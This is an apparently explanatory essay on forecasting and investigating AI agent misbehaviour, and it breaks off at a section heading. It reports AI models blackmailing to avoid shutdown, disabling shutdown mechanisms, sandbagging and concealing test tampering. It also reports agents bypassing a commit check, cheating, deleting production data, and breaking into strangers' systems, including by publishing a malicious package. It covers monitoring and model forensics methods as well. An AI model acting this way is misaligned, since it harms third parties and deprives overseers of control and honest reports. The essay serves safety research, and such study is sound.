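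The largest forecasting error by Williams and colleagues also involved context. Some OpenAI models had begun to use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Changes in what users asked for were far too small to explain the difference. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, and estimate that with a perfect match their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Their main forecasts also left out coding agents, whose behaviour depends much more heavily on files and tools. Giving an unreleased agent real tools would make the simulation more accurate but, as they point out, could cause the harm they were trying to forecast.

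Prevention raises the same problem, since every fix changes the context. Ana has a rate for the task as it was, with links and without a ban, but she has no counts for the task with the ban. Counts are often enough to predict what will happen if nobody does anything, but choosing between fixes requires filling in the other columns of the table without them.

She could fill them in by adding the ban, running the task again on disposable copies, and counting how often the agent deletes something. This is probably the best method for common failures, but it soon becomes impractical for rare ones. To show that one fix brings the rate below one in 1,000, she needs 3,000 clean runs, and she needs another 3,000 for each further fix or new kind of folder. With a reasonable guess about the cause, she would at least know which fix to try first.

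Two explanations can also fit all the counts so far but predict different behaviour in new situations. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give the example of a model that interferes with its own shutdown much less often than other models do. It may care less about its own survival, or it may be less inclined to interfere with procedures that people have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when something threatens the model without looking like a shutdown procedure. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how behaviour changes with context, as well as how often it occurs.

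They did this with 23 models in 11 staged settings, using over 600,000 runs. In each setting a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it, and they varied 12 features of the context independently. Explicit instructions not to act in ways people would disapprove of had one of the largest effects, so bans do often work. Other features affected different models in different ways. Adding a lot of irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more often and Meta's less often, so anyone who used the effect on one company's models to predict the effect on the other's would have got the direction wrong.

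Järviniemi and colleagues had tuned these settings until some models misbehaved, so the size of the effects may not carry over to ordinary work. But one of their smaller results matters for the "mere prediction" objection. Models committed the forbidden act about as often whether or not it would achieve anything. The researchers see this as some evidence that the models responded more to the salient parts of the story than to the consequences, though they admit that they made the consequences less prominent than the threats and conflicts. If they are right, a forecaster should pay attention to the story.

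### What "just prediction" predicts

"It was only predicting text" is equally true of an agent that deletes a folder and one that leaves it alone. We can't use the statement to forecast the next incident because it doesn't give a value for any P(A | m, c). To make a forecast, the objector must also say which continuation is likely in a given context.

Role-play, like misreading a link, can be one of the causes m in the formula once someone specifies the role. If an agent attempted blackmail because its prompt read like a thriller about a cornered AI, it should behave better when the prompt describes an ordinary working day.

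Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, in which a Claude model learned that an executive was about to shut it down, shows why the details matter. According to The Decoder, the company tested 16 models from several developers, and Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96% of the time in a text-only version. That rate comes from one very unusual context, and we should expect an office assistant to choose blackmail in a far smaller share of disputes. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other ways out.

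In the experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the scenario was real than when it stated that it was a test. For this model in this scenario, the result is strong evidence against a natural form of the role-play objection, which is that the model recognised the test and played along. If that were right, blackmail should have been more common when the model recognised a test. The result does not rule out another kind of role-play, in which the model continues the story as a character in it, without any sign that it has noticed it is in a story.

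The comparison sorts runs by what the model wrote, and whatever made the model write that the scenario was real may also have made it more likely to choose blackmail. Changing the context directly would be a better test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports such a test on a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without any added information. With a statement that the company and its mailbox were real, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where the statement was placed in the prompt. The statement therefore had no clear effect. This result does not overturn the one for Claude Opus 4, which is a different model, but it is a reason not to assume that telling a model "this is real" will have the same effect everywhere.

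Suspecting a test can even make behaviour worse. Google DeepMind found that its Gemini models sometimes take more undesired actions when they reason that a setting is contrived, typically because they treat it as a puzzle with an unconventional solution or as a simulation without consequences. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4's behaviour changed little across a broader set of automated tests when the model noticed that it was being tested, which it clearly did in about 5% of conversations. Suspecting a test can therefore improve behaviour, worsen it or barely affect it, and a forecaster who cites it as a cause has to specify the effect, the model and the setting.

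Anthropic also concluded in that report that when Claude Opus 4 acted badly in extreme scenarios, the goals it pursued were "largely drawn from those contexts". This is close to what Shanahan and colleagues would have expected, and it is reassuring about ordinary contexts that supply no such goals. It is much less reassuring about an agent that reads any email it receives, because an email could supply such a goal.

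*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) proposes that Claude fell into role-play because its safety training at the time, which consisted mostly of chats without tools, had not prepared it to act as an agent in a dilemma. On this hypothesis, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its initial training had taught it about how AIs in stories behave, much of it presumably from science fiction. If so, the model should behave worse when the AI in the scenario isn't named Claude, because the name links the role to the safety training. It did behave worse in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, though the rate of bad behavior was still quite high with the name Claude.

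The hypothesis also implies that different stories should produce different behaviour. The researchers generated fiction in which AIs act well, none of it specifically about blackmail, and trained a model on it together with documents about the character they wanted Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Training on good examples might help for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the model had been continuing a thriller, but the hypothesis has now passed two tests it could have failed.

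They also tried the more direct approach of training models on thousands of scenarios that resembled the blackmail test and showed the AI behaving well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A forecast of its behaviour based on its blackmail rate would have been too optimistic.

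A further experiment compared two copies of an older model. One was trained on the look-alike scenarios and the other on conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma. The second copy needed only about one twenty-eighth as much training text to reach the same low rate on the staged tests. It also did better than the first on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

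## How investigators find out why a model acted

Ana could change the task to tell an agent that thought it had permission from one that pushed on when blocked. Just repeating the task would not distinguish them, because both delete a live folder 10% of the time. The table keeps her invented rates and adds another possible change, listing the live folders in the prompt.

| Cause | Deletion rate, nothing changed | Prompt lists the live folders | Prompt bans deleting live folders |
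|---|---|---|---|
| Misread which folder was live | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Thought it had permission | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Pushed on when blocked | 10% | 10% | 8% |

Each cause would produce a different row of results. If the agent completes 60 tasks under the ban without deleting a live folder, it very probably had thought it had permission. An agent that pushes on when blocked would do this only about 0.7% of the time (0.92⁶⁰), and an agent that misreads links would almost never do it.

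Model forensics is the use of such experiments to find out why a model did something. *Model Incrimination* and *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by the same researchers, give the fullest account of the method.

### From a recorded session to an experiment

To rerun a session, Ana needs the full transcript and a snapshot of the files from that time. With only the transcript, she could read what the agent did but could not put it back in the same position. If the agent used a live service, such as a booking website, the service may respond differently on the rerun. The researchers suggest having a language model simulate the service's responses, much as Ruan and colleagues did.

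The investigator then reads the agent's written reasoning for ideas about the cause. This is the first step of the two-step protocol in *Model Incrimination*. The second is to test those ideas, mostly by changing the prompt or the environment. The investigator derives a prediction from each idea, such as that deletions will stop once the prompt lists the live folders. She restarts the model many times with and without that change and compares how often it takes the same action. A single restart would show little because the same model may delete the folder in one run and leave it in place in the next.

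The researchers practised on six environments in which models behave in worrying ways. Nobody knows the true cause of the behaviour in any of them, so the researchers looked for independent experiments that support the same explanation.

In one of the same team's earlier case studies, by Aditya and Gerson, DeepSeek R1 took a maths test and found a note from a previous copy of itself. The copy had written that it made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then had to report whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and in 46.9% of runs it answered no.

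R1 might have hidden the tampering because it objected to the weapons, or because it was the same model as the note's author and thought it should be consistent with it. Its written reasoning repeatedly gave the second reason. If that reason mattered, R1 should conceal less when somebody else did the tampering. The researchers changed the culprit to a human whistleblower, and the concealment rate fell to 7.4%. To check that R1 understood the question, they also changed the note so that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 hid this in only one of 86 runs.

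Resampling can also start partway through the reasoning. Aditya and Gerson restarted R1 from just before a given sentence 50 times and from just after it 50 times. In one session, the sentence that raised the concealment rate most, by about 21 percentage points, was a remark that the previous copy had already done the tampering. They did this for only two sessions, so the results support the main experiment but would not establish much alone.

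### Kimi and the blocked commit

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* sketches a full investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. Kimi had the small task of adding a type checker, a program that looks for a common kind of coding error, to a software library. It had to set the checker to run before every commit (a saved set of changes) and then commit a marker file. The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or bypass the check, which would violate the prompt. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

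Kimi often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. This suggests laziness, meaning only a tendency to choose whatever takes less effort. But Kimi might also have misunderstood the job and thought it should leave the errors alone.

If Kimi was bypassing the check to avoid work, it should do so less often when there is less work. As the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of bypassing fell smoothly. A misunderstanding could also explain this result, because a model that thought a huge clean-up was outside its job might still be willing to do a small one. So the researchers also described the situation in the third person and asked Kimi what to do. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did.

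The researchers then asked whether this was misalignment or a mistake, which depends on whether Kimi knew it was going against what the user intended. A model that knew it had done wrong might try to hide it, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, with a narrow option that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would catch it. If Kimi was covering up, it should have chosen the narrow option more often after bypassing the check than after fixing the errors honestly, but it did not.

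The investigators concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they said they could easily be wrong. The two conclusions are compatible, since a person can skip a chore to save effort and sincerely think that nobody will mind.

### When a closer look changed the explanation

The same post lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one case that looked like self-preservation, models working through maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, even though their instructions said to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown instruction, and that the behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction had priority. The experiment rules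 out a survival drive strong enough to override a clear order in that setting, but models with a very weak drive might also have obeyed the clearer prompt.

Hopman and colleagues investigated a blackmail scenario in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion. The model attempted blackmail 86% of the time when the prompt told it to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals, and 18% of the time without that instruction. Macar and colleagues examined the model's written reasoning and found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. One line of the prompt therefore explains most of the behaviour in this scenario, so it would help to check an office assistant's prompt for similar instructions before forecasting what it will do. The 18% rate without the instruction would be unacceptable in a real assistant and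 still needs an explanation.

Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini models have a habit of treating tests as puzzles or as simulations without consequences, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced misbehaviour by Gemini 3.1 Pro to this habit. An experiment on a later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fits this explanation. The model often cheated egregiously at puzzles, and changing the prompt hardly helped, but most of the cheating stopped when it had a human opponent.

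Aditya and Gerson traced another alarming result to confusion about what the user wanted. DeepSeek R1 was told that if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, it would lose its arithmetic skills and not be deployed. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, and its reasoning often included doubts about whether the user wanted a low score. When the researchers made clear in two ways at once that the user had not asked for a low score, the rate fell to 4.2%, and for OpenAI's o3 it fell from 31.6% to zero. The prompt still described the consequences of a high score, so a strong wish to avoid retraining should have kept the rate high.

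The researchers compiled the ten cases to make readers cautious about inferring bad intent from bad actions, and the cases do that well. But they are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often worrying behaviour is innocent.

### Rebuilding an incident without the logs

These experiments began with staged scenarios, and people outside the company usually have only a news report. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, show how much can be done with one. They treat a report as a claim that some hazard in the environment led to the harm, and build two offline copies of the situation, one with the hazard and one without. For each model they estimate:

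τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database belonging to another company, SaaStr, at a time when nobody was supposed to change the code. According to the report, the cause was that development work and the live website shared a database. In a reconstruction of the incident, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose automatic tests use the production database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

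Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications of 96 incidents, and the reported harm occurred in 89% of them. Depending on the model, agents caused the harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. This is strong evidence that the reported hazards can produce the reported harm, but weaker evidence about any particular incident, because the researchers ran current models and filled in details that the reports left out.

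Comparison with the control also leaves part of the model's behavior unexplained, because an agent that runs the tests in the control may be making exactly the same call as one that wipes the database in a different environment. Another experiment is more useful for finding out what the agents had missed. Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would delete the production database. The rate of harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the rate was between 83% and 98%, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

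An agent that stops when it learns the consequence of its action was probably making a mistake. When a note gave only the fact, without the consequence, most of the harm still occurred. The models may therefore have seen the shared database without working out what running the tests would do to it.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Investigators get their first ideas from a model's written reasoning, but the reasons a model states can differ from what changes its behaviour. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed the problem or otherwise blew the whistle in 65% of runs. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in every such run, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Removing the ethical problem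 from the files lowered the whistleblowing rate to 35%, an effect about three times as large as that of any other single change.

When the researchers made Kimi rank its reasons, it most often put human rights first, which agrees with the experiment. Its first answers were of little use for telling the reasons apart because it had endorsed so many at once.

Changing one detail at a time can also mislead investigators. When they moved the client from Myanmar to Sweden, the rate fell only from 65% to 59%. After they removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. The country mattered, but the stronger reasons had hidden its effect.

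*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a test of whether written reasoning influences a model's actions or, as some critics think, is added after the network has already decided. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different action. The model then gave the action that went with the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that went with the prompt. The reasoning clearly influenced the choice, but less so once the model already strongly preferred an action. An investigator who edits the last few sentences of reasoning before a deletion may therefore find that they had little effect, even if the earlier reasoning mattered a great deal.

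Deleting all of a model's reasoning is a poor test of how the reasoning affects its decisions, because deletion also changes the format of the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied when a model chooses to intervene. The base model intervened almost every time once the researchers removed its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, while restoring the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions back towards the original ones. The researchers conclude that the content of the reasoning has a modest effect of its own, and that deleting the reasoning exaggerates that effect.

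### Sessions that cannot be repeated

Even with perfect records, a rerun may not repeat the incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a review of the field, cites an earlier study that treats the randomness of a model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Investigators can partly address this by resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point to measure how often something happens, but the result can depend heavily on where they restart the model.

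Aditya and Gerson had models guess a secret number using unreliable hints. The program that gave the hints also revealed which file held the number, so a model could cheat by opening it. Kimi K2.5 cheated in six of 99 runs. The researchers took one of those six runs, kept only its first paragraph of reasoning, which dwelt on the rules of the task, and had the model continue from there 29 times. It cheated in 25 of them.

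An investigator who restarted only from the beginning might have called the cheating a fluke, while one who restarted only from the second paragraph might have thought Kimi nearly always cheats. Both rates are correct, and the difference between them shows how much the cheating depended on an opening paragraph that Kimi writes only some of the time. The rate from the beginning is the right one for forecasting the next session, unless that session has already opened in the same way.

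### When a test finds nothing

The weakest part of the Kimi investigation is the search for a cover-up, because it found nothing. How much that counts depends on how often a misaligned model would have shown itself:

odds of misalignment after the test = odds before × P(no cover-up | misaligned) / P(no cover-up | not misaligned)

Suppose an aligned model never hides its work, while a misaligned one would hide it half the time. A single test in which the model hides nothing then halves the odds that it is misaligned. But if a misaligned model would recognise the test and behave well, or would not understand which option hid its work, a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. Repeating the test does not help, because the same problem affects every run.

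The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same difficulty with much more elaborate tests. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, AISI describes putting three Claude models to work as coding agents in a simulated AI company and giving them chances to sabotage safety research. None of them did. The simulation was so realistic that models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks run inside it from real use. When asked, however, the models could still distinguish the alignment tests from harmless real work, because the tasks themselves were recognizable as tests. AISI also warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

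Investigators can test a method for detecting misalignment by trying it on models whose intentions are already known. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a rough version of this test. Two models repay a friend, and both appear to send the money to an address that is one letter off. The first had hidden instructions to use the wrong address. The second did the task honestly, and the researchers then edited its context so that the wrong address appeared everywhere. A good investigation should find that the first model used the wrong address on purpose and that the second did not. Until methods have passed many such tests, it is hard to know how much a failure to find misalignment should reassure anyone.

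### Whether there is a motive to find

The "mere prediction" objection can also be raised against words such as "laziness" and "cover-up". If a model only predicts text, it may have no motives to investigate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in models need better evidence before anyone relies on them for critical safety decisions.

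The researchers who practise model forensics acknowledge that there might be no single motive behind a model's action of the kind we expect in a person. In a passage that comes mostly from Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers who proposed the persona selection model, they say that one part of a network might drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. Something in the underlying network might also affect what the Assistant character does without the character having access to it.

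The investigators define a motivation as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain what a model does across a variety of contexts. Kimi can be lazy in this sense without feeling tired, if the amount of work a task requires predicts when it takes shortcuts. Any such factor, including a specified role, can serve as m in the forecasting formula. Because the factor has to apply across contexts, one experiment cannot establish a motivation. Cutting the number of type errors shows that effort matters in one coding task, but calling Kimi lazy in general requires finding the same pattern in other tasks.

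The distinction between a mistake and misalignment is harder to preserve in this way, because it depends on what the model knew. After Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at the number game, the researchers asked it whether opening the file was a legitimate solution. It said yes about 80% of the time, but never when they asked the same question in the third person. Kimi evidently had the information needed to judge the action illegitimate, but usually did not apply that judgement to itself. Whether it "knew" depends on which answer we count, and there may be no further fact to discover. Someone choosing a safeguard can still use both answers, for example by testing whether a separate copy of the model would object when reviewing each action.

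### What outside investigators need

Most of these experiments used models that anyone can download and run. When an agent belonging to a large AI company does something serious, outsiders usually lack both the model and the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what outsiders would need to investigate. It follows the example of aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from the airline's management to an error in the cockpit.

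One proposed scheme divides the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with excessive access or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. One incident can involve all three. If a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to screen incoming text is a system factor. The developer can improve the screening, and the user can block the page.

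To test such explanations, investigators need logs of the agent's actions, access to the system and its documentation, and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. They want developers to keep this material and give it to investigators on request. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts in AI security, also finds existing forms of incident report inadequate for agents, and warns that better ones will raise new privacy problems. A full log of Ana's session, for example, would include whatever the agent had read in her files and email.

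METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a more demanding framework on 28 July 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. METR (2026) had already rated incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it did to conceal this.

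Under the framework, investigators then try to find out where the behaviour came from, including whether specific training runs rewarded it and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. To do this, outsiders would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also have models retrained without parts of that data. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Even a developer with this access may not find a clear answer. When Anthropic searched its training for the source of biased reasoning in one of its models, it could not identify a single root cause.

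The first large outside inquiry was much smaller than that. According to METR's report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They mainly studied how the agents acted and reasoned during one week in July. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents from training and OpenAI's own investigation. This was a reasonable way to learn how the agents behaved, but it was unlikely to reveal which parts of their training had made them behave that way.

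These investigations depend on records that the agent has not altered. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical security infrastructure.

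## The 2026 security-test intrusions and their different causes

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic investigated four of its own models, each of which had broken into strangers' computers during a security test. Anthropic had most of what METR wants investigators to have. Its first explanation was that the models had thought they were in a simulation, but it withdrew much of that explanation six weeks later. Its experiments suggest that the intrusions had less in common than one would expect from the damage.

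### Four tests that reached real systems

All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which AI companies use to measure how well a model can hack. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic did not tell them which systems they were allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

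In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user at a fictional company. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It entered that company's web application and downloaded users' data. This happened in four runs of the exercise, and in the most aggressive one the model also deleted a user's account.

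Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. It spent most of the session trying to get an account there. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic thinks that all 15 belonged to security companies that inspect new packages. One company's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

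An unnamed research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It searched for the machine, reached the internet, and mistook neighbouring systems for other contestants' targets. It broke into one and downloaded files. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but another configuration error had disabled the command for doing so, and seven further attempts also failed. It then entered a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic discovered this incident only in August and has studied it less closely than the others.

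The intrusions had real effects even if the models were only playing a role. People who say they were have an unusually good case here, because Anthropic had cast each model as a hacker in a made-up scenario, but the companies were not part of that scenario and lost control of real data.

### From false belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered the first three incidents and attributed them mainly to the models' false belief that the systems they found were part of the exercise. The models stated this belief in their reasoning. Anthropic had told them that they were offline, and security exercises often include realistic details. The company judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

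Even in July, Anthropic described exceptions. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic thought Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of the ideal regardless of what the model believed, because it had gone to such lengths to publish its package. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment that attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

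In several experiments, most of them on Mythos 5, the model reached a different conclusion about whether the systems were real. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the session, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably real. During the session, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. For 72% of its actions, it had dismissed the evidence as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it had ignored the question.

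This comparison is less damning than it looks, because the separate copies had not read the prompt. A model whose developers have told it that it is offline should need more evidence before it concludes otherwise:

odds of real after the evidence = odds before × strength of result₁ × strength of result₂ × …

The strength of a tool result is how many times more likely it is on the real internet than in a simulation. Suppose the prompt puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against the internet being real, and one result has a strength of two. The odds are still 500 to 1 against, so the model is right to keep calling the internet a simulation, though a copy that never read the prompt would reasonably lean the other way. But ten such results, if independent, bring the odds to about even, and a few more make it likely that the internet is real. The model can therefore use the prompt to justify dismissing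 any one result, but hardly to justify dismissing hundreds.

The exception is a hypothesis that explains all the results at once, such as that the internet the model sees is a perfect replica. The research model adopted this hypothesis after testing it at length. Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test. Anthropic thinks some of its actions, such as searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, should have made it doubt that it was still in an exercise.

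The prompt also cannot explain why the model's answers changed over time, because it stayed the same throughout. Researchers paused the session at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later the figure was about 15%, and by the time it published the package it was close to zero. Over the same period, the evidence that the internet was real had only grown.

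Mythos 5 also contradicted itself. When it acknowledged that it might be causing real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it retracted this and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back what it was doing. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise, though Anthropic does not consider this a large effect. In one exchange it said there was a 5% chance that its target was real, but when asked why it was continuing despite that chance, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

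These contradictions fit Shanahan and colleagues' view of chatbots. If a chatbot's character never settles on one object in a game of twenty questions, an agent's character may not settle on one view of where it is either. That is a reason to distrust the model's admissions as much as its denials. It also makes the July account hard to defend, because it relied on what the models had written. Results from Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal states are weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less certain than it wrote, but the company considers them inconclusive on their own.

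Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. We can go some way without settling that. Suppose an agent goes ahead with an action as long as

p ≤ t

where p is the probability it assigns to the target being real, in whatever sense it assigns probabilities, and t is the highest such probability at which it will still act. On the July account, Anthropic's own prompt had made p too low, and there was nothing wrong with t. Biased reasoning also makes p too low, but the model is at fault. Recklessness means that t is too high.

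A misinformed, biased or reckless model could make the same malicious upload, but each is likely to respond differently to better evidence. The misinformed model should stop, the biased one may explain the evidence away, and the reckless one may accept it and continue.

### What stopped each model

To find out, Anthropic replayed parts of the first three incidents with some details changed. The table gives the share of replays in which the model carried on.

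| Model | Fewer signs that the target was real | More signs | What brought the figure to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 45% | About 45% | A tool result stating outright that the machine was on the public internet |
| Opus 4.7 | 69% | 67% | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
| Research model | 100% | 94.5% | Reasoning made to begin by saying that the target was real |

The rows cover somewhat different actions, so percentages are better compared within a row than between rows. Anthropic used AI models to grade the replays and trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, since an overly strict grader would probably affect both conditions alike. A replayed model's context also includes its own earlier misbehaviour, which may make it more likely to continue.

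For Mythos 5, the researchers chose the point just before it committed to publishing the package, and added details suggesting a live system to the preceding tool result. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test about as often as before. In one replay, it wrote that this looked like either the real package store or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

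A high t would produce this result. The added details raised p a good deal, but not above t. The outright statement raised it above t, and the model then never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. The July account was therefore partly right, because whether the target was real did affect what Mythos 5 did, but the model stopped only when it was close to certain that the target was real.

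A reminder of the rules also worked, but its effect weakened quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time immediately after a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, 55% of the time if it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% after three turns. Without the reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two models.

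Of the results in these experiments, the momentum effect may best fit the "mere prediction" objection. A system that continues text tends to extend the patterns in it, and each step of an attack strengthens the pattern. An agent trying to finish its task might act the same way, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a single warning at the start of a session as long as this one, with nearly 1,900 actions, seems unlikely to have much effect by the end.

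Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, so a record showing that the business was years old added almost no new information. But it also said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to be there, most often explaining that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. The site also contained user accounts whose names suggested a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there. If so, earlier intrusions had made the site look more like a legitimate target to later agents.

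Information about permission restrained Opus 4.7. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the site from 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of that 23% it only read data. The operator's note ended all contact. Like the agent in Ana's table that thought it had permission to delete a live folder, Opus 4.7 needed to be told the action was forbidden, rather than given more facts about its target.

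Opus 4.7 rarely considered whether it had permission, so it is a little generous to say it "thought it had permission". In replays of the key moments, it raised the question of ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who had given it permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it recognised every time that it had none.

The research model reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Separate copies of the model classified 66% of the evidence from this stretch as signs of a real system, while the model had classified only 31% that way at the time. When researchers suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it agreed at least in part every time, and in 28% of its answers it also concluded that the internet was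 real.

The model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be lucky. When researchers replayed the session from the moment the model recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always stopped when they started its reasoning for it with a statement that the target was real.

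How bad a 5.5% stopping rate is depends on whether the model gets an independent chance to stop every ten actions. If it does, it will stop within 120 actions about half the time. But if its decisions are strongly correlated, a session that continues past one chance to stop will probably continue past the next, and the attack could go on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

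Researchers replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if it thought a fault in its environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid reason. In every replay from the point where it lost its target, the model gave up within four turns. In replays from the later point where it was working out whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Without this option, when the model had unambiguous evidence that systems were real, it left them alone but always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

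The research model seems to have gone wrong largely because it could neither finish its task nor quit. The early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to quit eight times, looks like a similar case, but this is a guess because Anthropic has not replayed that session.

### Similar harm, different forecasts

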